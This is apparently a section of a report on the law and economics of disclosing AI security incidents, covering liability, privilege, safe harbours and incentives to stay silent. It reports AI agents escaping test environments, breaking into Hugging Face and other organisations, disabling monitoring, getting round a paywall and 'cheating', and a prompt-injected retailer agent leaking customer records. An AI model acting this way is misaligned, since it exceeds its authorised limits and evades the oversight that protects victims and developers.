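A frontier developer testing its own agents has fewer excuses for missing an incident, because it controls the test environment and the logs. Better monitoring would help, but OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs without recognising their importance. Developers therefore also need a rule requiring staff to report any unexplained sign that an agent has gone outside its limits to someone with the power to stop the test.

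## Legal exposure from reporting, and legal protection for those who report

When staff do report an incident internally, whoever decides whether to tell outsiders will often ask a lawyer first, and the lawyer has good reason to be cautious. As Hoefer points out, a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. These details are as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as they are to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

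### How a report becomes evidence

Suppose the online retailer whose agent emailed a hundred customers' records to an attacker decides to warn the agent's vendor. A short draft of the letter gives the hidden text, the date and the version of the software. A longer draft adds that a technician had noticed in March that the agent obeyed text from strangers, and that the company put off the repair until after its spring sale. The longer letter could hurt the retailer in several ways:

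- **It fixes what the company knew and when.** The customers' lawyers would otherwise have to prove that the retailer knew of the weakness. The letter does it for them.
- **Opponents can obtain it.** In an American lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and can demand them from outsiders such as the vendor. Marking the letter "confidential" does not prevent this.
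- **It can contradict earlier claims.** If the retailer's website promised prompt security repairs, the letter suggests that the promise was false.
- **It can bring in a regulator.** An agency that learns of one incident can demand records of others.

The vendor needs only the short draft, a technical warning, to fix the flaw. That warning carries much less legal risk than an honest account of causes, so a cautious lawyer might allow the warning but block the account. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix things, but that rule may not cover a written analysis of what went wrong.

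### What a plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove

To prove negligence, the injured party has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused it a loss. It does not have to show bad intent. The outcome depends heavily on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, so a record of earlier warnings is important evidence.

Consumer-protection claims concern what a company told people or concealed from them. California's unfair competition law lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation without showing that anyone relied on a misleading statement. Private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property.

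Computer-crime law is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into a server on its own. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without authorisation. An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would need to prove intent by the company or its staff. OpenAI had told its agents to attack practice targets, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by the company, according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Malice is not the legal test, but nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

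Merken and Scarcella describe another possible theory, that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Recklessness alone does not fit the computer-crime statute well, since even its offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional access. Knowledge may become easier to argue with each incident. If a developer reports that agents escaped from a test environment and then runs the same test there without fixing it, the developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a second escape. That would not show that it intended the escape, but it would greatly help a negligence claim.

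### Privilege, contracts and competition law

Companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach, partly to keep the findings out of court. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a separate rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an AI agent's logs show a break-in, the other side in a lawsuit can demand the logs even if a lawyer has studied them.

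Legal protection for investigators' reports is also uncertain. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that a security firm had written under the direction of the bank's lawyers. The bank had already been paying the firm for similar services, would probably have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit, and had given copies to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Target had more success protecting its investigation in a 2015 case because it had run two, an ordinary one to understand its breach and a separate one to advise its lawyers.

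These rulings discourage the written, shared analysis that incident reporting needs. A lawyer who wants to preserve privilege will limit who sees the analysis, ask for oral briefings and perhaps prefer that nobody write down a root cause. Sharing a privileged analysis with an outside evaluator usually waives attorney–client privilege, so an investigation like METR's review of the Hugging Face attack works best with raw records, which were never privileged. A company without a legal department gets fewer such instructions but may not know what it can safely write.

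Contracts can also restrict reporting. A vendor's terms may forbid customers to publish details of its product, and a testing firm may owe confidentiality to the developer that hired it. Some insurance policies forbid the policyholder to admit liability without the insurer's consent. The policyholder can usually comply by describing the attack without admitting fault, but reading the contracts first takes time in the days when a warning is most useful.

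Competition law seldom prevents an exchange of technical warnings. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk grows if competitors discuss prices, customers or release dates. Two frontier developers could safely tell each other how an agent escaped. If they then agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed the weakness, a regulator might treat this as an agreement to restrict competition, even if the delay was sensible.

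### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a doctrine about conduct that endangers the community at large. Besides penalties, Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

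The complaint uses OpenAI's disclosures in each of the ways a company's lawyer would fear. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment. OpenAI's August report had described such signs. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's earlier assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with what happened, and calls them misleading. It also cites OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone adds that Bonta used two later OpenAI publications: an October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

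These are allegations, and at least one is open to dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But according to OpenAI's August report, its own staff made the connection on 20 July and then told Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and cited its detailed technical and independent reports as evidence of openness.

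Those reports may not have caused the lawsuit, because the attack would have become public without OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced it, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so they would probably have identified OpenAI even if the company had kept quiet. The attorney general began investigating after the attack, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. At the end of September, his office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in an inquiry it had announced in August (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

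An investigation was therefore likely either way, but OpenAI's candour probably made the case stronger and easier to bring. Hugging Face could describe the break-in, but it could not know that OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet in May. The state might have learned this through subpoenas, though only after a longer dispute, judging by its complaint that OpenAI answered them mostly with published material and redacted messages.

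In the complaint, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. A developer could conclude that it should publish less, because the state will quote what it publishes, or that it should publish everything, because partial disclosure earns little credit. Google and Anthropic also acknowledged that their models had broken into outside companies, and neither is a defendant in this suit. This suggests that an admission alone does not provoke a suit, but the evidence is weak because their incidents were smaller.

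### Private plaintiffs and the EU's AI Office

In a second California case, developers were sued despite their silence. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask a court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint opens with examples of agents acting out of control, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police and an Anthropic model that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. All of the examples involve OpenAI or Anthropic, but the groups sued the other three companies as well. They also quote Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies have to warn investors about such risks, so complaints can also draw on statements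 that companies were required to make.

OpenAI itself notified European authorities of the Hugging Face breach. Herbosch argues that the EU AI Act required this, while Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests it may not have. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office then sent them formal requests for more.

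The Commission had not begun formal proceedings by 6 December, although press reports in October described this as an investigation. It had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Proceedings could open in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

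OpenAI's notice probably did not cause the inquiry, because the company had already told the public about the breach on 21 July and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers twelve days later. Euractiv found that the AI Office also knew about the RubyGems incident without a formal report from OpenAI.

Anthropic's case is better evidence that disclosure can attract a regulator's attention. No victim or journalist is known to have revealed its model's three break-ins before the company did, so the AI Office may have learned of them from Anthropic. If Anthropic had stayed silent, it might never have received the questions. Legal risk therefore discourages voluntary reports most when nobody outside the company knows what happened, which is also when those reports matter most. A developer avoids little legal risk by keeping quiet once a victim has the evidence, as Hugging Face did.

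### The legal risk of concealment

Hiding an incident can create more legal liability than the incident itself. In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had taken data on what turned out to be about 57 million passengers and drivers. Ten days earlier, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission about a previous breach. His team paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward honest researchers, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Nobody told the Commission. Uber's new management disclosed the breach a year later.

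In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the Commission's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing of a federal crime and taking active steps to hide it. The court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Uber had separately paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by the states and the District of Columbia over its failure to notify people.

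The case does not make it a crime to keep an AI incident secret. Uber was already under federal investigation, the law required it to notify drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken, and Sullivan did more than stay silent. A furniture company that deletes a false note from its agent's memory and tells nobody has done nothing comparable. But a frontier developer that has received a subpoena could commit obstruction by hiding a related incident, destroying logs or giving investigators a false account.

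Civil claims can also rest on alleged concealment. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, described in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, alleges that the company concealed ChatGPT's dangers and suppressed internal safety warnings. The suit concerns harm to users rather than security incidents, but a plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer that hid a report of a break-in.

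Whether the fear of such claims outweighs the fear of reporting depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an incident will cost a company $1 million in liability if it becomes known, whoever reveals it, and has a 10% chance of coming out if the company stays silent. Reporting then costs $1 million, while silence costs an average of $100,000 plus a tenth of any extra penalty for concealment. The extra penalty would have to exceed $9 million before silence cost more than reporting. If the chance of exposure were 50%, it would only have to exceed $1 million.

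The calculation leaves out reputation and the benefits of warning others, but it helps explain why the same law could encourage OpenAI to disclose in July, when Hugging Face had the evidence, and discourage disclosure by a company that no outsider had observed.

### Protections for those who report

Governments can also reduce the liability that companies face when they report. If a safe harbour halved the liability for companies that came forward, the concealment penalty in the first example would need to exceed only $4 million instead of $9 million. The actual reduction depends on whom the protection binds, because a promise from one regulator leaves other regulators, the states and private plaintiffs free to act.

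| Protection | Who and what it covers | Does it bind states? | Does it bind private plaintiffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Organisations that share technical information about cyber threats | Yes, when in force | Yes, but only in suits over the sharing itself |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting law of 2022 | Incident reports to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Yes | They cannot use the report but can sue over the incident |
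| EU's NIS2 directive | Voluntary reports to national cybersecurity authorities | It limits EU governments | No |
| GovAI's proposed pilot | Developers that report early and candidly | Depends on who enacts it | Depends on who enacts it |
| White House task force's reported advice | AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents | No | No |

**The 2015 Act** protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or, through an approved channel, with the federal government. The term covers information needed to describe a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control or a flaw that someone could exploit. No one can sue a company for sharing this information in the ways the Act allows. Federal and state regulators cannot use the shared information to take enforcement action over the company's lawful activities. The Act also creates an antitrust exemption,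 and a company keeps its legal privilege over what it gives the federal government.

The retailer's short letter would fit this law well, because the hidden text is a technical description of an attack. The sentence about postponing the repair probably would not, because nobody needs it to identify the threat. An account of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment could qualify on the same basis, but an explanation of why staff ignored an alert might not. The customers could still sue over the leak itself.

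Congress let the Act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Act protects information shared after that date only if Congress has extended the Act again, so a company should check before relying on it. Information shared while the Act was in force remains protected.

**The 2022 law**, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is mainly meant to make organisations in sectors such as energy and healthcare report serious cyber incidents to CISA, under a rule that the agency has to write. It also allows voluntary reports and gives them the same protection as required ones. Courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and opponents cannot obtain it through discovery, nor can they do so with drafts and other documents created solely to prepare it. Federal and state governments cannot regulate the organisation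 on the basis of information they obtained only from the report, unless they accept such reports as a way of meeting their own requirements. Sending the report does not waive privilege.

The protection covers only the report. The customers' lawyers can still use the retailer's logs and ordinary emails to prove the same facts. The law is also written for incidents that endanger information or computer systems, so it would suit the retailer that suffered an attack better than a developer whose agent had broken its limits without entering anyone's system.

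**In the EU**, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive lets organisations report voluntarily to national authorities. A voluntary report must not create obligations that the organisation would not otherwise have had, but this rule does not prevent a criminal investigation or a civil claim.

The pilot proposed in the GovAI brief would test safe harbours for frontier developers that report early and candidly. Its reach would depend on which legislature adopted it. California could restrain its own officials and limit claims under its own law, but it could not stop Florida from suing. Only Congress could create a safe harbour that applied in every state.

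**The task force's advice** seems the most limited. In November, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI, recommended that agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. A month earlier, it had warned developers of consequences if they failed to report. Officials now thought the existing standards for regulatory action might discourage companies from sharing information.

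Emergent, a software company, attributes the advice to an administration official rather than to a published order. It also dates the meeting to both a Thursday and 14 November, which was a Saturday. Even if the account is right, the advice would not grant immunity, because each agency would have to adopt it and could presumably change its mind. California announced its lawsuit against OpenAI two days after Emergent's report, and the federal advice could not have prevented it.

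None of the measures in the table clearly protects a company that publishes a full account on its website. The two American statutes favour technical exchanges and confidential reports to government, and the 2022 law also exempts reports made under it from freedom-of-information requests. A lawyer who follows these incentives will advise a company to report privately rather than publish, even if other users of the same agent would learn more from a public post.

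### Employees and outside researchers

Employees and researchers who report need separate protection because the company itself may retaliate against them. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect employees of other companies, and at frontier developers it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

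Outsiders who test an AI product risk breaking computer-crime law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not bind state prosecutors, and the vendor could still sue. A vendor can remove much of the remaining risk by promising in its disclosure policy not to take legal action, but many vendors have no disclosure policy.

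### Whether safe harbours excuse negligence

A safe harbour can also protect a company that deserves to be sued. If a law had given developers full immunity for every incident they described within a week, OpenAI could have disclosed two months of missed warnings in July 2026 and escaped liability for them. Hugging Face would have borne its own costs, and other developers would have had less reason to act on their alarms, knowing that prompt disclosure would protect them from liability.

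Supporters of safe harbours usually respond by proposing limits on them. The most important limit is that the law protects the report but not the conduct it describes. Under a rule like the one in the 2022 law, California could not use OpenAI's confidential report in court, but it could still sue and use logs, witnesses and anything OpenAI had published. The state would be about as well placed to sue as if OpenAI had never reported, and CISA would know what had happened.

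Lawmakers can add other conditions:

- The company has to report promptly and fully, and loses protection if it lies or leaves out important facts.
- The protection excludes crimes and deliberate or reckless conduct.
- Victims keep their right to compensation, even if a regulator gives up its fines.
- The company has to preserve the evidence and repair the cause.
- The protection expires unless lawmakers find that it has produced useful reports.

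Each condition also makes the promise less attractive. If the protection excludes reckless conduct, a plaintiff can allege recklessness after almost any serious incident. California, for example, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. A company deciding whether to report could not be sure that a court would reject such an allegation, and it would be least sure in the worst cases. A rule based on a document's purpose is easier to apply in advance than one based on the company's state of mind.

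Protecting only the report therefore seems better for a confidential channel. Victims are no worse off than if the company had not reported, and the company has one less reason to stay silent. It still has some reason to, because an investigator who reads a protected report may learn where to look. The 2022 law bars regulators from acting on information they obtained solely from a report, but if an agency later finds the same facts elsewhere, the company may struggle to prove whether the report led the agency to them.

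## Reputation, competition and the decision to stay silent

Legal liability is only one of the costs a company weighs before it reports an AI security incident. Customers may leave, rivals may learn something useful, and journalists may start asking about other incidents. Against these costs the company has to set the risk that somebody else reveals the incident first. If it considers only its own interests, it will disclose when:

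net cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of exposure after silence

The net cost of reporting is what the company expects to lose by reporting the incident, including legal costs, minus anything it gains. The cost of exposure after silence includes the damage from the incident becoming known and any extra penalty for having hidden it.

In a hypothetical case, disclosing an incident would cost a company $4 million, and being exposed after staying silent would cost it $10 million. If the chance of exposure is 30%, silence costs $3 million on average, so the company stays silent. Above a threshold of 40%, silence costs more on average than disclosure, so the company discloses. If legal protection cut the cost of disclosing to $2 million, the threshold would fall to 20%.

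The chance of exposure depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. An incident with a 10% chance of becoming public in any one year has a 19% chance of becoming public within two years and a 41% chance within five. If the threshold for disclosing is 40%, an owner who expects to keep the business for at least five years would disclose, but a manager who expects to leave in two would not.

A company can also tell only the victim. Suppose this costs $500,000 and halves the cost of later exposure to $5 million, because the company can show that it did not hide the incident from the people it affected. Telling only the victim is then the cheapest choice when the chance of exposure is between 10% and 70%. That would fit the record of 2026, when developers told victims more readily than they told the public. But victims can make the incident public, as the Australian government did. If telling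 the victim raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 50%, it would cost $3 million on average, compared with $2 million for silence.

Few companies could estimate any of this reliably, and some people report incidents because they think they should, regardless of the consequences. The rule still helps predict whether a change in law or circumstances will make an undecided company more or less likely to report.

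### Why silence does not look like bad news

A company would gain nothing by staying silent if outsiders always assumed the worst about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this could happen. Suppose four AI vendors had zero, one, two and three serious incidents last year, and customers know that every vendor has counted its own. If all four stay silent, customers assume an average of 1.5 each, so the vendors with zero and one gain by publishing their figures. Customers then assume an average of 2.5 for the other two, so the vendor with two incidents publishes as well. Everyone can then work out the number for the last vendor. Economists call this process unravelling.

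The pressure to disclose depends on customers knowing that each vendor has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price. The explanation that grew out of this work is that investors often don't know whether a manager has any news. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, describe how a manager with good news announces it, while one with bad news stays silent and investors can't tell that manager from one with no news.

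AI incidents fit this explanation well. Suppose 100 companies use AI agents, and 20 of them have had an incident that would reduce the company's value by $10 million if investors knew about it. Investors know that 20 companies were affected but not which ones. If every company stays silent, investors mark each one down by the average, $2 million. An affected company that discloses its incident loses $10 million, so staying silent saves it $8 million, largely at the expense of the 80 companies that had no incidents. Those 80 would like to announce their clean records, but a clean record may only mean that nobody looked for incidents, so they can't easily prove their claim and unravelling never starts.

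Dye was also writing about information whose disclosure affects a company's share price but not its future earnings. Reporting a break-in, however, can reduce earnings directly by driving away customers or helping a rival, which gives companies a reason to stay silent even when investors are suspicious.

People may not be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game in which one player could reveal information to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the other players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. AI customers get very little feedback, because they seldom find out which silent vendors had something to hide.

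It is harder for a company to stay silent when outsiders know that something has happened, even if they don't know what. In Dye's later model, from *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has received information. Hugging Face's announcement in July 2026 had a similar effect, although it did not name OpenAI.

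Theory also predicts which incidents companies will hide. Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who cares only about the share price will disclose moderately bad news and withhold extremely bad news, while a manager whose interests are close to those of investors will do the opposite. The first prediction is more worrying for AI, because outsiders most need to hear about the worst incidents.

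### How share prices react to breaches

Researchers have tested these ideas on listed companies that suffered ordinary cyberattacks. They usually use event studies, which compare a company's share price around the date of the news with the price expected from the wider market's movements.

*Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (2024) reviews several of these studies, including those by Johnson, Kang and Lawson and by Lending, Minnick and Schorno. Most such studies rely on attacks that companies announced themselves. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne also studied attacks that companies withheld from investors until outsiders discovered them, as they explain in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Block's *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) examines 54 reports filed under the SEC's rule on such incidents.

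| Study | Events | Period | Average change in share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues (2017) | Data breaches | Around the breach | −0.37% |
| Lending and colleagues (2018) | Data breaches | One year | −3.5% |
| Amir and colleagues | Attacks that the company disclosed immediately | Three days; one month | −0.3%; −0.72% |
| Amir and colleagues | Attacks that the company withheld and outsiders discovered | Three days; one month | −1.5%; −3.56% |
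| Block | Attacks reported under the SEC's rule | From the day before filing to five trading days after | −3.07% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the one-month figures from Amir and colleagues mean a loss of $72 million after disclosure and $356 million after discovery by outsiders. If these figures were suitable for the disclosure rule, they would give a threshold of about 20% (72 ÷ 356), so a company facing a one-in-four chance of exposure should disclose.

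But Amir and colleagues found that the attacks companies hid were more severe than those they disclosed, judging by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. This matches the prediction that managers who care about the share price hide the worst news. Disclosing one of the hidden attacks would probably have cost much more than 0.72%, so the true threshold is higher than 20%. Some of the fall after discovery may still be a punishment for secrecy, but the figures in the table cannot show how much.

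Amir and colleagues estimated from the difference between the two reactions that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened. This differs from the 40% in the illustration above, which was the chance of future exposure. Before an AI incident becomes public, suspicion about any particular company is usually far below the level at which managers would disclose.

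The companies that hid attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. Both findings suggest that outside attention matters, and frontier developers get far more of it than an office furniture maker does. The data cover 2010 to 2015, well before the SEC adopted its current rule. In those years listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks, while a single Verizon report counted more than 20,000 breaches in the American private sector. This comparison overstates how much listed companies hid, because many of those breaches must have happened at companies with no public investors to inform.

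Block's larger average comes almost entirely from small companies. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while shares in the rest rose by 0.43%. If this is right, a small listed company has much more reason to fear disclosure than Google or Microsoft. But Block did not adjust the returns for movements in the wider market, and sorted companies by their current value rather than their value before the attack. A company whose shares collapsed afterwards was therefore more likely to count as small, which would exaggerate the difference. The filings also cover only incidents that the companies judged important to investors.

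### Share prices after AI incidents

Evidence on AI incidents is much thinner. In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) report an average short-term loss of 21.04%, after adjusting for expected returns. They studied only five companies, so one very bad week at one bank could account for much of that average. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Jiang and colleagues found smaller reactions to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the relevant risk. This could encourage companies to publish general warnings, which are easy to write, without encouraging them to report actual incidents.

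Investors may not yet pay much attention to AI security as a separate risk. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure how exposed companies were to different kinds of AI risk. It found consistent effects on share returns only for misinformation. The study concerns exposure to broad news themes, so a serious break-in could still hurt the company involved.

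None of this applies directly to organisations without listed shares, including OpenAI, Hugging Face and most of the shops and manufacturers that use AI agents. They have to worry about customers, lenders and business partners instead. Two of the studies reviewed in *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* attribute the fall in share prices after cyberattacks to reputational damage, which private companies can also suffer.

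A damaged reputation costs a company money only if the people who are angry can take their business elsewhere. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (Fiebig, 2019) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit-rating agency from which attackers stole the data of more than 143 million people. Its paying customers were banks and phone companies, whose own data were safe. The people whose data were stolen had no contract with Equifax to cancel. Airlines differ because the passengers who would die in a crash also buy the tickets.

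An AI developer whose agent breaks into another organisation is closer to Equifax, because the victims are not necessarily its customers and may have no business to withdraw. They can still complain, as the Australian government did over Services Australia. The online retailer whose agent leaked customers' records is closer to the airline, since the people it harmed can shop elsewhere. The developer therefore has less to fear for its commercial reputation from admitting that its agent broke in than the retailer has from admitting that its agent was attacked.

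### What rivals gain from a report

Suppose that two rival vendors can each spend $50,000 investigating an attack on their own AI agent and writing a report that saves the other $200,000. If both do so, each ends up $150,000 better off. But a vendor that reads its rival's report and writes none gains the full $200,000, while the rival loses $50,000. Left to themselves, both may therefore keep quiet.

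*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) analyses a more general version of this problem. It models two companies that each stand to lose a fixed amount if an attacker breaches their security, and that can each spend money to reduce that risk. When they share information, part of each company's spending also protects the other. Each can then reach its earlier level of security for less money, so both spend less and both benefit. Whether security improves or worsens overall depends on how easily the shared information replaces a company's own spending.

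The information a company shares protects its partner rather than itself, so each company has a reason to break the agreement by withholding its own information while still benefiting from the other's. Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing will not reach its potential without additional incentives. They also assume that a company gains nothing when its rival suffers a breach, which leaves out a stronger reason for silence. If customers would switch from the rival after a breach, a company that warns it about an attack gives up some of those sales.

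A competitor's disaster can also frighten customers away from the whole industry. In the study of AI incidents at five financial companies, the wider industry lost 0.13% over three days. The loss is tiny and the sample very small, but this is weak evidence against the idea that rivals profit. AI developers may be more exposed to each other's failures, because one escaped agent can lead to restrictions on all of them. That would give them a reason to warn each other, though not necessarily to tell the public.

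*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, customers have more confidence in companies that share security information and invest in protection, so sharing increases demand and reduces the pressure to compete on price. When one company shares more, its rival responds by sharing more. The benefits are greatest for large companies and in highly competitive industries, and companies share more when one of them commits first. Frontier developers are large and compete fiercely, so the model would predict a good deal of sharing among them.

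*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) identifies why the models differ. If shared information mainly replaces a company's own security work, companies are tempted to free-ride. If sharing attracts enough customers, one company's sharing encourages the other to share too. Which case applies to AI depends on who the customers are. A bank choosing an agent vendor might ask whether the vendor exchanges information about attacks, but customers of a furniture maker that uses AI probably won't ask whether it warned its competitors about prompt injection.

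Even in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, companies need extra incentives to share as much as would be best for society. Laube and Böhme (2017) surveyed this research in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* and also concluded that organisations often share less than would be best for society. They warn that many theoretical studies assume sharing is beneficial without evidence to test that assumption. These models therefore cannot settle how AI companies will behave.

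### Trade secrets and extra scrutiny

A report can also reveal information that a company would prefer to keep from its competitors. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that one of the models involved was a powerful model it had not yet released. A fuller explanation of why the agents cheated might include their instructions and how OpenAI scored their work and trained them. Competitors would value all of these details, and publishing a trade secret normally ends its legal protection.

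Developers can often leave secrets out of a warning. To protect others, the furniture maker would need to share the hidden instruction that fooled its agent, but not the price list. Secrets are harder to remove from a report on causes, because the training method may be both the cause of the agent's behaviour and the company's most valuable secret. Arnold and Llerena argue that disclosure laws need clear rules on confidentiality for this reason. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a missing detail was a real secret or merely embarrassing.

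Reporting in confidence reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the recipient may leak the report. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a dispute in January 2003 between a security company, Next Generation Software Services, and CERT, a government-sponsored centre that received reports of software flaws. The company accused CERT of passing its information to third parties, including potential competitors, and stopped working with it.

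Established companies may also see their incident records as an advantage over newcomers. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) describes insurers that worried about sharing data on cyberattacks and asked why they should give up their lead to new entrants. A large AI developer could ask the same question, because it has seen its agents go wrong in ways that a start-up has not yet encountered and can use those cases to train better monitoring systems.

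Openness can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents. One finds and publishes nine, while the other finds and publishes two. A newspaper comparing the published totals would conclude that the first was far less safe. Arnold and Llerena predict that, while reporting remains largely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this, since California's lawsuit drew on the company's publications, but OpenAI also had the most serious known incident, which may explain the scrutiny.

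### Whether candour can be an advantage

A company might still gain from being known for its candour. Customers may trust a vendor that explains its failures, engineers who care about safety may prefer to work there, and lawmakers may listen to a company that gives them useful evidence. If these gains outweighed the drawbacks of disclosing, the company would report even incidents that nobody else could discover.

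The best evidence for a commercial benefit from disclosure comes from Gordon, Loeb and Sohail, who found in 2010 that companies that voluntarily disclosed information about their cybersecurity had higher market values and more easily traded shares. But the finding is a correlation, and well-run companies may be both more valuable and more open. Voluntary statements about security also differ from admissions of failure, because a company can describe its defences without mentioning a break-in.

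OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report other people's misuse of their products. If customers rewarded openness about failures, the two companies would probably report their own incidents, including minor ones, just as regularly. Most known disclosures of such incidents followed pressure from victims, journalists or rivals, which suggests that developers do not expect to benefit from candour in most cases.

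The case that disclosure gives a company influence over the rules is no stronger. In August 2026, OpenAI published its long technical report and urged California to toughen its AI law. The report may have made that advice more credible, but California still sued the company in November, and OpenAI's notice to the EU's AI Office did not satisfy the regulator. Candour may still have helped, since OpenAI might have fared even worse had it stayed silent. The argument that disclosure helps recruitment rests mainly on plausibility. A company that hides failures risks losing the employees who would be most upset to discover them, and some of those employees might reveal the failures.

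Disclosing an incident probably helps a company most when it was the victim of an attack and responded well. Hugging Face's announcement made the company look competent as well as unlucky. A developer whose agents carried out the break-in, or a deployer that ignored a known weakness for months, can't present itself that way.

### Before a share sale

A company planning its first public sale of shares has unusually strong reasons both to disclose and to stay silent, which are described in *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading*. Ordinary investors worry that better-informed ones will buy up the good offerings and leave them with the bad ones, so they offer less. Disclosing more reduces that disadvantage and can reassure them. But strategic silence can raise the expected price, because investors who are unsure whether bad news exists will not fully allow for it.

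Suppose a developer plans to sell $10 billion of shares, and reporting a break-in by one of its agents would reduce the proceeds by 2%, or $200 million. If a reputation for openness recovered half of that loss, the net cost would be $100 million. Hiding the incident could cost far more if it came out after the sale, because American law lets buyers sue over important facts omitted from the offering documents. If exposure would cost $1 billion, the developer would expect to lose less by disclosing once the chance of exposure exceeded 10%, or 20% without the gain from openness.

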